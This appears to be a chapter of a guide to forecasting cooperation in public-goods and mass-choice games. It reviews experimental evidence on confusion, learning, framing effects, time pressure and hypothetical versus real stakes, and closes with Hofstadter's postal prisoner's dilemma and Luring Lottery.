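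Players who read the explanation gave 40% of their points in a single decision, compared with 46% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only drops of about 19 percentage points or more, so it does not rule out a fair amount of confusion under standard instructions. The more useful result is that people still gave 40% after reading that giving nothing would earn them the most.

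Cotten and colleagues found something similar in a pilot with 25 students in an environmental economics course. The instructions explained that the game was about voluntary contributions to a public good and that giving nothing was perfectly reasonable. Only three students failed to identify the best selfish choice, yet contributions started at about 50% and were still 40% in round ten. The students were classmates, so the result may not apply to strangers, and the instructions may have encouraged them to think about the public good.

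In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants extra training and required them to answer ten questions correctly. At most 4% got a further question about the best selfish choice wrong. Participants gave significantly more to people than to computers, and Wang and colleagues suggested that those who gave to computers were mainly following social norms.

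Critics replied that the participants were still confused. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) note in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of participants in Wang and colleagues' second experiment answered incorrectly when asked whether the best selfish contribution depends on what others give. It doesn't, because each dollar given loses the giver the same amount whatever the others do. Some participants may have thought their choice could influence other players' choices. In a much larger experiment with 2,042 people, by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, about 40% incorrectly answered a question like the one that Wang and colleagues' participants had found easy.

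In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. Without one, the Wang experiment can't show how much the training reduced confusion. It does support the narrower claim that people give more when others benefit, even after careful training.

These results justify lowering the estimate only slightly when the instructions are clear. If the organiser in the earlier example told all 400 strangers that keeping their $10 would earn them the most, a sensible estimate of cooperation would be about 40% instead of 45%.

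### The analysis of 237 games

If players learn from their earnings that giving loses them money, contributions should fall fastest when the loss is easiest to notice. Burton-Chellew and West (2021) tested this prediction in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, using results from 237 public-goods games in 129 studies with 17,940 participants. Groups had between 2 and 100 members, the MPCR ranged from 0.02 to 0.8, and every game lasted at least five rounds.

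A player who gives $10 at an MPCR of 0.4 loses $6. In a group of four, however, the other three players' contributions could add anything from nothing to $12 to the player's earnings, which makes the loss hard to see. The player controls $6 of a possible range of $18, or a third. Burton-Chellew and West call this share the player's influence:

influence = (1 − MPCR) / [(1 − MPCR) + MPCR × (N − 1)]

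| Players | MPCR | Loss from giving $10 | Most that others can add | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | $6.00 | $12.00 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.8 | $2.00 | $24.00 | 8% |
| 40 | 0.4 | $6.00 | $156.00 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | $9.60 | $39.60 | 20% |

The first experiment tested whether influence affects learning. In Oxford, 216 people put virtual coins into a "black box" and saw what came out. They didn't know that they were in groups or that their coins benefited anyone else, so they could improve their earnings only by trial and error. In groups of three with an MPCR of 0.4, where influence was 43%, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. In two versions with influence of 11% and 12%, contributions ended slightly above 50%.

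Across the 237 games, contributions averaged 49% in the first round and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. Burton-Chellew and West estimated how four measures were related to the speed of this decline. One was the correlation between a player's contributions and earnings in simulations where everyone else chose at random.

| Measure | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
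| MPCR | 0.26 | 0.17 to 0.35 |
| Influence | –0.44 | –0.58 to –0.31 |
| Simulated correlation | 2.47 | 1.84 to 3.09 |

A positive coefficient means that contributions fell more slowly when the measure was higher. The measures have different scales, so their coefficients can't be compared directly. The simulated correlation is always negative, and closer to –1 when the loss is easier to notice. Its coefficient implies that contributions fall about 1 percentage point per round faster in a game where the correlation is –0.7 than in one where it is –0.3. That is a large difference compared with the average fall of 2.4 points.

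Two more results support the learning explanation. Influence mattered less when players could see what their groupmates earned, as we'd expect if they were learning from others that giving less paid more. Burton-Chellew and West also examined ten games with an MPCR above 1, in which giving everything was best for both the player and the group. The 255 players gave only 66% of their money at first, and contributions rose faster when players had more influence. Altruism can't explain why players initially held back a third of their money, but confusion or spite can.

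Burton-Chellew and West also tested explanations based on fairness and on patience with free riders when the public good was more valuable. None fitted the data nearly as well. These tests assumed that the mix of cooperative types stays the same when group size or MPCR changes. That assumption is doubtful, since Gächter, Lee and Sefton found that most people changed how they responded to a partner when payoffs changed. A higher return might also make conditional cooperators match others more closely, which would slow the decline without any learning.

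Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (2022) avoids some of these problems. They varied what 616 people in Lausanne saw after each of nine rounds. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster in groups whose members saw only their own earnings than in groups whose members saw only what others had given. Conditional cooperators who understood the game should have responded at least as strongly to others' contributions as to their own earnings.

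Learning is therefore probably an important cause of the decline, but may not be the only one. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber found that simple learning could not produce the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators. The speed of the decline is also little help in explaining why contributions start at 49%. The Oxford players started at a similar level without knowing that anyone else was involved, but groups can reach the same average for different reasons.

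The evidence is less clear for very large crowds. Contributions declined at nearly the same rate in Pereda and colleagues' games with 92 and 933 players, which fits the similar levels of influence, about 9% in the smaller game and 10% in the larger one. But the simulated correlation would be about –0.7 in the smaller game and –0.96 in the larger one, because the random choices of hundreds of people average out, and that difference implies that contributions should have fallen faster in the larger game.

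### A model in which costly mistakes are rarer

Players can also make mistakes when they broadly understand a game. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one, and a mistake becomes rarer as it becomes more costly. Players also correctly allow for the others' mistakes. In the most common version, the chance that a selfish player chooses to give in a two-option game is:

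chance of giving = 1 / (1 + e^(loss/μ))

The loss is how much less the player expects to earn by giving than by keeping. The number μ measures how prone the player is to error. Suppose players must give all or none of their $10, and μ is $4. At an MPCR of 0.4, giving loses $6, and the formula predicts that 18% will give. At an MPCR of 0.8, giving loses $2, and the prediction rises to 38%. In either game, almost nobody would give if μ were close to zero, and about half would if it were very large.

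A higher return can therefore increase cooperation even if every player is selfish. But when keeping always pays more, this kind of error can't raise the cooperation rate above 50% in a two-option game. A rate above that requires another explanation, such as concern for others or a systematic misunderstanding of the rules.

In this example, the loss is the same whatever the others do. In a threshold game, it depends on how likely the others are to contribute, so a contribution rate is an equilibrium only if the formula, given that rate, predicts the same rate. In the earlier five-player game, three players must contribute $1 each to earn everyone $10. If μ is $1 and each player contributes with a probability of 75%, a player's chance of being pivotal is 21% and the expected gain from contributing is $1.11. The formula then predicts that 75% will contribute. No other rate meets this condition,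 so with this much error, nobody contributing is no longer an equilibrium.

An analyst who chooses μ after seeing the results can fit a wide range of cooperation rates, so a forecaster should use the μ estimated from an earlier, similar game. The model also assumes that errors depend only on how much players lose by making them. Confused players who copy others or react to irrelevant numbers don't fit that assumption, which may be why Cotten and colleagues estimated from their model that players were altruistic towards computers.

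### Three ways to check a cooperation rate

A short quiz is the easiest check. It should ask about both the player's own earnings and the group's, because people may understand only one of them. In Cotten and colleagues' experiment, all of the students who played with people knew what would earn the group the most, but 13 of the experiment's 53 participants didn't know what would earn them the most personally. These questions suit a public-goods game with an MPCR below 1.

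| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| If the others give $20 in total, how much should you give to earn the most for yourself? | Nothing |
| Does the amount that earns you the most depend on what the others give? | No |
| How much should each player give for the group to earn the most? | Everything |

In a threshold game, the second answer is usually yes. Players should receive a small payment for correct answers and have plenty of time, since Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in Public Good Games*, warn that time pressure may cause confusion. Asking people whether they understood is not enough. In Struwe and colleagues' *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% said they hadn't fully understood the task, but others may have misunderstood it without knowing.

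If players who pass the quiz cooperate much less often than those who fail, confusion is probably raising the overall cooperation rate. The comparison isn't perfect, because those who pass may differ in other ways, such as having studied economics.

Having some players play with computers gives a rough range for how much people would give if they made no mistakes. Suppose players randomly assigned to human partners give 45% of their money, and those assigned to computers give 20%. The 25-point difference depends on having real partners. The other 20 points come from a mix of mistakes, habits and other motives. Without the mistakes, and with nothing else changed, giving would probably be between 25% and 45%.

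The third check is a game in which the best selfish choice is to give some money but not all of it. For example, a player could get back $1.20 for each of the first $4 they give, and only 40 cents for each further dollar. A selfish player would give $4. Giving $7 could be generous or mistaken, but giving $2 costs both the player and the group money, so kindness can't explain it. If many players give less than $4, the experimenter should suspect that many of those giving more are confused too. *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory* reports that players of such games made few mistakes, and that with repeated play their average contribution followed the best selfish choice.

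## Testing whether the wording changes the result

People who understand a game perfectly may still choose differently when its wording changes but its rules and payoffs stay the same. This is called a framing effect. In one-shot public-goods games, most measured effects are under 10 percentage points. Names such as "Community Game" have had larger effects in two-person prisoner's dilemmas, though not always in the same direction. A forecaster who has a cooperation rate for one wording and needs to predict it for another should test both if possible.

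### Writing two versions with the same payoffs

Suppose there are four players and the MPCR is 0.4. In the usual giving version, each player has $10 and decides how much to put in the pool. In a taking version, the pool starts with $40 and each player may take out up to $10. In a harming version, each player gets a $12 bonus and $10 to divide between two accounts. A dollar in the first account pays its owner $1 but costs every other player 40 cents, while a dollar in the second pays its owner 40 cents and affects nobody else.

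| What players do | Giving | Taking | Harming | You end up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | $0 + $16 | $0 + $16 | $4 + $12 | $16 |
| Only you defect | $10 + $12 | $10 + $12 | $10 + $12 | $22 |
| Only you cooperate | $0 + $4 | $0 + $4 | $4 + $12 – $12 | $4 |
| All defect | $10 + $0 | $10 + $0 | $10 + $12 – $12 | $10 |

The payoffs also match when players cooperate partially. An experimenter should check every combination this way, because two descriptions can agree in the obvious cases and differ in a less obvious one, such as an exact tie.

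Versions with equal payoffs can still have different defaults. A player who does nothing keeps the money in the giving version but leaves it in the pool in the taking version. If 10% of players ignore the question and the experimenter records the starting position as their choice, the two cooperation rates will differ by 10 points even if everyone else chooses identically. Requiring an active choice removes the problem.

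Wording can also change the apparent timing. "The others have left their money in the pool" suggests that they have already chosen, while "the others may leave their money in the pool" does not. Players may also wonder whether everyone else is reading the same description. Both versions should state that everyone is, because a name can't help a player guess what the others will do if they haven't seen it. The same checks apply to retellings of the button vote, such as one that replaces the blue button with a giant blender.

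The experimenter should then assign the versions at random to people recruited at the same time. If one wording is polled in April and another in May, the results may differ because different people answered. It also helps to check that players noticed the wording. In *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), a study of game names in Zurich, participants had to enter the name of the session before making any decisions.

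Measuring participants' expectations and comprehension as well as their choices helps show why an effect occurs. The questions should come in the same order in both versions. Reported expectations should be interpreted with some caution, because Bauer and Wolff (2018) found that people may adjust them to fit a choice they have already made.

Detecting a small effect requires a large sample. If individual contributions have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experimenter needs about 570 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. If players have only two options and about half cooperate, the number rises to about 1,600.

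### Helping or harming, giving or taking

Public-goods experiments usually find more cooperation than theory predicts, while experiments on competing firms or shared resources usually come close to the prediction. In *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, Andreoni (1995) asked whether this was because contributing to a public good helps others, while overusing a resource harms them. He compared a positive and a negative description of the same ten-round public-goods game, much like the giving and harming versions above. Players gave about a third of their tokens under the positive description and about a sixth under the negative one. His explanation was that the good feeling from helping others is stronger than the bad feeling from harming them.

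Experimenters have more often compared giving with taking. *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice* (Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt, 2006) lists seven earlier studies and describes higher contributions in the giving version as the typical result. But Brewer and Kramer (1986) found that people left more in a shared resource than they gave to a public good.

Dufwenberg and colleagues compared giving and taking versions with 255 students in Bonn, who played once in groups of three with an MPCR of 0.5. Students gave 26% of their tokens in the giving versions and left 19% in the taking versions, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The versions differed more clearly in what students expected others to contribute, which was 38% in the giving versions and 24% in the taking versions.

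The largest of these comparisons found a smaller effect. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) recruited 3,653 British residents on Prolific for two studies. Without a time limit, contributions were 66% in the giving version and 61% in the taking version. The paper calls these versions "provision" and "maintenance", because players in the taking version must preserve a public good that already exists. An earlier laboratory experiment by Gächter, Kölle and Quercia found a difference about four times as large relative to the spread of individual choices. These results suggest that a taking version lowers contributions by about 5 percentage points online, and possibly by more in a laboratory.

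### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

In the best-known experiment on game names, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) varied only the name. They had 48 male college students play seven rounds of a two-person prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". Cooperation was about 35 percentage points higher in the Community Game. Peers had picked the students as likely cooperators or likely defectors, but these reputations did not predict their choices. A second study, with 40 Israeli pilot trainees and similar names in Hebrew, also found more cooperation under the community name.

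The trainees' flight instructors and college students who hadn't played wrongly expected about the same amount of cooperation under both names. Forecasters who only ask themselves whether a name would matter may make the same mistake.

In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and Munkhammar repeated the comparison in Stockholm with a single round and far more students. Each player earned 50 Swedish kronor if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 5 and the defector 80. Cooperation was 18.5 percentage points higher when the game was called the "Community Game" in the instructions than when it was called the "Stock Market Game".

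The table combines most of the results collected in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* with that study's own one-shot result and the Bonn students' contributions in the giving version. A positive difference means players cooperated more under the first name.

| Names compared | Game | Participants | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community, Wall Street | Prisoner's dilemma, seven rounds | 48 | +35 |
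| Community, Stock Market | Prisoner's dilemma | About 228 | +18.5 |
| Community, Stock Exchange | Prisoner's dilemma | 204 | +11 |
| Community, Banker | Prisoner's dilemma | 52 | –9 |
| Community, neutral | Public goods | 40 | +21 |
| Teamwork, Paying Taxes | Public goods | 528 | +9 |
| Community, Stock Exchange | Public goods | 93 | –0.5 |
| Community, Wall Street | Public goods | 96 | –1.5 |
| Tax Avoidance, neutral | Public goods | 95 | –2 |
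| Community, neutral | Public goods | 117 | –6 |

None of the differences in the public-goods games was statistically significant, although those of 21 and 9 points came close. Weighted by number of participants, the average advantage of the community name was about 12 points in the three one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and about –1 point in the two public-goods games that compared it with a financial name. Those two games had only 189 participants in total, so the true effect could be several points in either direction.

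The same name can also mean different things to different people. In Bonn, the word "community" lowered contributions, if it had any effect. Dufwenberg and colleagues suggest that the German word they used, *Gemeinschaft*, has had negative associations since the Second World War, and that students at a large, anonymous university may not expect much from a community. The researchers later repeated the giving version with 48 students at St. Gallen, a small Swiss university with a strong shared identity.

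| University | Name | Expected from others | Given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn | Neutral | 41% | 29% |
| Bonn | Community | 34% | 23% |
| St. Gallen | Neutral | 45% | 34% |
| St. Gallen | Community | 53% | 52% |

The name made no statistically significant difference to giving at either university, but under the community name the St. Gallen students gave significantly more than the Bonn students. The researchers thought of the explanation after seeing the Bonn results. They then tested it on new people, which makes it more convincing, though the St. Gallen sample was small.

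Names may also matter more when people play repeatedly. In the Zurich study, 188 students first played once in groups of four, with the name "Community Game", "Wall Street Game", "Environment Game" or just "Game". Average contributions ranged from 52% to 59%, with no significant differences. The students then played ten rounds with changing partners. Contributions again started at similar levels, but over the ten rounds they averaged 56% in the Community Game and 37% in the Wall Street Game. Each name had only two sessions, and students in the same session influenced one another, so this result is less certain than the number of students suggests. By contrast, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports higher contributions under the name "Wall Street" in another repeated game, in which some players chose before others.

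### Providing and maintaining under time pressure

Isler and colleagues also tested whether quick choices differ from slow ones. In groups of four, each player could either contribute up to 10 tokens to a shared pool or, in another version, withdraw up to 10 from a pool of 40. Each token in the pool returned half a token to every player (an MPCR of 0.5). In the first study, some players had to decide within 10 seconds, some had to wait at least 10 seconds, and some had no limit. The limits made no difference to contributions, perhaps because 10 seconds was long enough to think, so the second study shortened the limit for quick choices to 5 seconds.

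| Study and time limit | Provision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| First study, no limit | 66% | 61% |
| First study, both limits combined | 67% | 60% |
| Second study, within 5 seconds | 66% | 58% |
| Second study, after 10 seconds | 66% | 64% |

Time to think raised contributions in maintenance by about 6 points and had no effect on average contributions in provision. Isler and colleagues suggest that people need a moment to restrain an impulse to take available money. In provision, the share who gave nothing rose from 0.8% under time pressure to 4.8% with a delay, so a few people may have decided to free ride after thinking about it. But the first study showed no such rise, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

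The evidence that time limits had different effects in the two versions is also fairly weak. The result was barely statistically significant, and 41% of the people with a 5-second limit missed it. Across both studies, the gap between provision and maintenance was 13.5 points among people who decided within 5 seconds and 1.4 points among those who took more than 10. This fits the same explanation, but people who decide quickly may differ from slow deciders in other ways.

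After choosing, players answered two questions about the payoffs. In maintenance, 62% knew what would earn themselves the most, compared with 44% in provision. But only 60% in maintenance knew what would earn the group the most, compared with 75% in provision. Players seem to pay more attention to their own gain when the choice is described as taking, and to the group's gain when it is described as giving.

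Players also expected others to contribute more in provision (60%) than in maintenance (51%). Based on their contribution tables, 63% of players were conditional cooperators in provision and 52% in maintenance. Players thought others would find contributing nothing less acceptable in provision than in maintenance.

Isler and colleagues used each person's table and stated expectation to predict their contribution. The predictions were within one token of the actual contribution for 57% of people. But on average they implied a gap of only 2 points between the versions, while the actual gap was more than 5. Expectations and willingness to match others therefore seem to explain part of the framing effect, but perhaps not all of it.

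### The dispute about quick choices

The time limits come from a larger debate. In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people under time pressure contributed more than people who had to wait. They argued that people learn to cooperate in daily life, where it often benefits them, and carry the habit into one-shot games. In their view, some people who have time to think realise that cooperating won't benefit them this time.

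The original analysis left out people who broke the time limit, which can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose 60 of every 100 people decide quickly and give 60% of their money, while the other 40 decide slowly and give 45%. The average is 54%. If an experimenter drops the slow people from the time-pressure group but keeps everyone in the delay group, the two groups will average 60% and 54%, even if time pressure changed nobody's choice. Tinghög and colleagues raised this problem in 2013, and Isler and colleagues kept everyone in their analysis.

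In 2017, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues reported the results from 21 laboratories that repeated the original experiment. Across all participants, people under time pressure gave 0.4 points less than those who had to wait, but they gave 10.4 points more when the analysis included only participants who obeyed the time limits.

Kvarven and colleagues (2020) pooled 82 experiments, with 29,315 participants, that used time pressure, distracting tasks and other methods to make people rely on intuition. Intuition increased cooperation slightly overall, but there was no clear effect without the six experiments that told people to rely on emotion. Isler and colleagues suggest that cooperative habits and selfish impulses may cancel each other out, or that intuition matters little compared with people's willingness to match others. In either case, the fact that players will choose quickly is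 not enough reason to forecast more cooperation.

### Three explanations for framing effects

Wording can change how much players care about helping the group, how well they understand the payoffs, or what they expect others to do. The same rise in cooperation could come from any of these.

An experimenter can test whether a name changes preferences by using a game in which expectations about other players' choices don't matter, such as the dictator game, where one person divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) used this game to test social labels in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, and the Zurich study cites their results as evidence that such labels don't change preferences.

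Ellingsen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by changing their prisoner's dilemma. In one variation, a computer chose for the other person, who knew nothing about the game. The computer cooperated as often as real players had under the same name, but the active players didn't know the rate. The name made no difference in this version or in another where the other person knew about the game, so players weren't cooperating in the Community Game just to make a good impression. In the last variation, one player chose first and the other saw that choice before responding. Again the name had no effect, even on the second players, who no longer had to guess what the first would do.

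These results suggest that the name mattered because it changed what players expected of each other. Ellingsen and colleagues note, however, that they did not compare simultaneous and sequential play within one experiment. Players might also have expected more cooperation because they thought the name would make others kinder.

Contribution tables offer another test, because each row fixes what the others give. In the Zurich study, Wall Street players filled in slightly more generous tables than Community players did. In Isler and colleagues' studies, conditional cooperation was more common in provision games than in maintenance games. Framing the choice as giving or taking may therefore affect preferences in a way that changing the game's name usually doesn't.

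Players' understanding also seems to matter more when the wording contrasts giving with taking. When Isler and colleagues controlled for players' answers to each of the two payoff questions, the difference between the versions was no longer statistically significant. But players answered those questions after choosing, and the researchers had not planned this analysis. A better test would be to explain the payoffs thoroughly to half of the players in each version and check whether the difference between versions is smaller among them.

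### Why it can be reasonable to respond to a name

If wording changes what players expect, responding to it can be rational. Dufwenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call either "let's get 7" or "let's get 9".

| Your choice | The other player chooses A | The other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 7 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose A, and also for both to choose B. A player should choose A only if the other is more than 87.5% likely to choose it too. The name "let's get 9" may make a player that confident, while "let's get 7" suggests that the other will choose B. A player who chooses A under one name and B under the other is using the only available clue about what the other player will do.

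*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes framing effects in language generally as a sensible response to messages that convey different information.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player should ignore the game's name, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But the name can matter to a player who dislikes being ahead. In Ellingsen and colleagues' game, defecting against a cooperator earns 80 kronor and puts the player 75 ahead. If each krona of that lead feels like a loss of 0.6 kronor, defecting is worth only 35, compared with 50 for cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns 20. Cooperating is therefore worth 15 more against a cooperator and 15 less against a defector, so this player should cooperate if the other is more than 50% likely to. A name that raises that likelihood from 45% to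 55% would switch the player's best choice from defecting to cooperating.

In a threshold game, even a selfish player may have reason to respond to the wording. In the earlier five-player game that needs three contributors, contributing loses money on average if each other player has a 5% chance of contributing, but gains money if that chance is 50%. Wording that makes cooperation seem normal can therefore make contributing seem worthwhile. Wording that makes success seem almost certain can discourage contributing, because the player's contribution probably won't be needed.

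A name can also change what players think others expect of them. Dufwenberg and colleagues imagine a dictator game with $1,000 to divide, called either "let's split a grand" or "the German tipping game". Someone who dislikes letting others down might give half under the first name and very little under the second, although the recipient has no say in either case.

### Adjusting a forecast for wording

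Suppose the 400 strangers in the earlier example, who would probably give 45% of their money, take from a pool instead. A sensible estimate is that they would leave about 40%. If the organiser keeps the giving version but calls it the "Community Game", the estimate should stay at 45%, because studies of one-shot public-goods games haven't found a reliable effect of the name. In a two-person prisoner's dilemma, cooperation could be about 12 percentage points higher under a community name than under a financial one, as long as the players associate communities with cooperation.

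Even a small wording effect can matter if the crowd is near a threshold. In the 100-player game that needed 50 contributors, wording that lowered the expected cooperation rate from 48% to 42% would cut the chance of success from about 45% to about 25%. A forecaster who doesn't know the exact wording should widen the range around the estimate.

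## Checking whether unpaid answers match choices with something at stake

Many reported percentages for mass-choice games come from polls in which nobody gains or loses anything. Unpaid answers can closely match what people do for very small sums, but in some games people become more selfish once the money matters to them. In open online polls, the people who answer may also differ from those who don't.

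### How a poll answer can differ from a real choice

People can tell a pollster they would give away $10 without losing the money, and they may enjoy looking generous. Having nothing at stake can also make people answer carelessly.

A poll that shows its running result gives later voters a strong hint about what others are choosing. Suppose a conditional cooperator expected 45% to cooperate but sees that 65% have. The average contribution table of Fischbacher and Gächter's Zurich students implies that a 20-point rise in expectations increases giving by 8 or 9 points. A few early votes can therefore influence thousands of later ones.

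Self-selection can distort a poll even if every answer is sincere. Suppose half of the people who see a poll would cooperate, and they are 1.5 times as likely to vote as the others. Cooperators then cast 60% of the votes. Collecting a million votes instead of a thousand would not reduce this error.

### Paid and unpaid choices in the same game

Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, had 1,195 British residents on Prolific decide how to split £1 with a stranger. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, in which everyone, one person in ten, or nobody received real money. Average giving was nearly identical in all three groups. Four years later, they repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new people.

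| Sum to divide | Everyone paid | One in ten paid | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | About 42% | About 42% | About 42% |
| £5 | 31% | 42% | 41% |

With £5 at stake, real payment lowered giving by about 10 percentage points. A one in ten chance of payment made no difference, perhaps because it made the £5 worth only 50p on average. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suspect people treated the real £1 almost as if it were imaginary. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the participants' average age (32 and 45), so comparisons between the rows are less reliable than comparisons within each row.

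Average gifts at £1 were equal, but the distribution of choices differed. In most comparisons, splits at or near half were 6 to 10 percentage points more common when the money was hypothetical, while slightly fewer people gave everything away. In a game with only two options, such a difference could change the cooperation rate even if the average gift stayed the same.

Some people in the unpaid groups may have thought the money was real. In a separate test with 299 people, fewer than 30% of those who read that payments were "hypothetical" believed there was no chance of real money. When the instructions said outright that the money was not real, 70% believed it. People who read the explicit wording also gave more, an average of £2.03 out of £5 compared with £1.64. Experiments that use the word "hypothetical" may therefore understate the effect of real payment. But people who read that word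 in the earlier £5 experiment gave an average of £2.05, so the difference in giving between the two wordings needs to be replicated.

In this game, nobody has to guess how a crowd will behave. In a mass-choice game, real stakes could also change what players expect of one another, so the drop in cooperation could be larger or smaller than 10 points.

### Why equal averages can mislead

Paid and unpaid choices may differ even when an experiment finds no significant difference, because a small experiment can easily miss a real one. The £1 experiment had about 400 people per group, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 6 points, but it could have missed a smaller gap.

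*Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) raises a different problem. Even if paid and unpaid players cooperate at the same average rate, a change to the game may affect them differently. Suppose an experimenter tests two names for a game and gets these cooperation rates.

| Payment | Neutral name | Community name | Average |
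|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Paid | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The name raises cooperation by 10 points among unpaid players and has no effect on paid ones. Comparing only the averages would miss this and suggest that payment doesn't matter. Detecting it requires an experiment that varies both the name and the payment. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both payment and another feature. The difference in averages between paid and unpaid participants often poorly predicted how payment changed the other feature's effect, and sometimes had the opposite sign.

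He accepts that comparing averages is the right test when researchers only want to know a level, such as the cooperation rate in one game. But the averages often differ too. He cites a review by Camerer and Hogarth in which 26 of 36 studies found that hypothetical stakes changed the typical result on at least one measure. The studies covered many kinds of task, so we can't tell from the count how often payment changes cooperation.

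### What happens when the stakes are large

Larger stakes could reduce cooperation by making generosity more expensive, or by making people think harder and notice that defecting pays more. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether money improves reasoning. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi well-known reasoning problems with no bonus, a bonus of up to $1.30, or one of up to $130, more than their typical monthly income. The largest bonus made the students take about 40% longer, but it clearly improved their answers in only one of six tasks. Between 40% and 90% of their answers were still wrong.

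A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that confusion will disappear when the stakes are high. But Enke and colleagues note that in strategic games, where the result depends on other people's choices, higher stakes often bring behaviour closer to the equilibrium. Marwell and Ames's students likewise gave somewhat less when they played for five times as much money.

Television shows have offered much larger sums. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied 574 finalists on the British show *Golden Balls*. At the end of each episode, two finalists privately chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that player took it all, and if both stole, neither got anything. The jackpot averaged about £13,400 and reached about £100,000 at its largest.

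Overall, 53% of finalists chose to split. The rate was highest for small jackpots, fell as jackpots approached the median of £4,300, and levelled off at about 45% for larger ones. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that contestants saw a few hundred pounds as "peanuts" compared with what they might have won. A sum's effect on cooperation may therefore depend partly on what players compare it with.

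The 45% matches the usual rate in public-goods games, but the two figures measure different things. The finalists had already played several rounds together and could make promises just before choosing. They were less willing to split with someone who had earlier tried to vote them off the show. Millions of viewers might judge them, and the producers had picked them to create a good mix of characters. Stealing was also only weakly dominant: a finalist who expected the other to steal would get nothing either way, so they could split and look generous without losing any money. The show is good evidence that many people still cooperate when thousands of pounds are at stake, but its 45% is not a reliable estimate of the rate in an anonymous crowd.

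The 45% starting estimate for public-goods games comes from paid experiments, so it doesn't need a correction for hypothetical payment. For an unpaid survey about a sum that people would notice losing, a reasonable correction is to lower the reported rate by about 5 percentage points, while allowing for a drop of 10 or more. The evidence is too limited for a precise correction, and it doesn't cover stakes such as life and death.

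### The prisoner's dilemma by post

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter sent a prisoner's dilemma to 20 friends, with *Scientific American* providing the money. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints the letter and results. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their pairings with all 19 others. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing, and two defectors earned $1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing.

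If everyone had cooperated, each player would have earned $57, and if everyone had defected, each would have earned $19. Six of the 20 players (30%) cooperated and earned $15 each, while the 14 who defected earned $43 each. Cooperators would have earned more than they would under universal defection only if at least eight players (40%) had cooperated.

Hofstadter hoped his friends would use superrationality, but the cooperators gave other reasons. One flipped a coin. Another didn't want to appear as a defector in an international journal, which shows that the choices were not truly anonymous.

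Hofstadter chose whom to invite, so the players hadn't selected themselves, but his friends were not typical of the public. One of the defectors, Robert Axelrod, was an expert on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Even among people much like these friends, the true cooperation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, because the sample was only 20 people.

### The lottery with a shrinking prize

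Hofstadter also announced a "Luring Lottery" in his June 1983 column in *Scientific American*. Anyone could send a postcard stating how many entries they wanted. Requesting more entries improved the sender's chance of winning, but the prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries.

More than 2,000 people replied, and just over half of them (1,133) asked for a single entry. If everyone had done so, the winner would have received up to $500. But one request for a million entries was enough to reduce the prize to less than $1, and at least 68 people asked for a million or more. Some competed to describe the largest number they could think of, so the prize was practically zero.

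The large requests are weak evidence of greed. Anyone who expected another reader to destroy the prize could write an enormous number for fun without making anyone worse off. Hofstadter had expected this result, which was one reason he was sure the lottery posed no risk to the magazine.

Because readers chose whether to enter, the cooperation rate among them could have been much higher or lower than the share of single entries. In Hofstadter's ideal plan, each reader would roll an imaginary die with thousands of sides and enter only if one particular side came up. Nearly everyone who followed the plan would send nothing and be missing from the count. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully, which would mean around 80% of them stayed out. Some wrote to say they had rolled and lost, but many of the rest probably just didn't bother.

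### Asking for the smaller amount

The magazine *Science 84* later ran a contest in which readers could ask for a smaller or a larger sum of money. If too many asked for the larger sum, nobody would get anything, and too many did. That outcome alone shows only that the share of requests for the larger sum was above the limit, so most entrants may still have asked for the smaller one.

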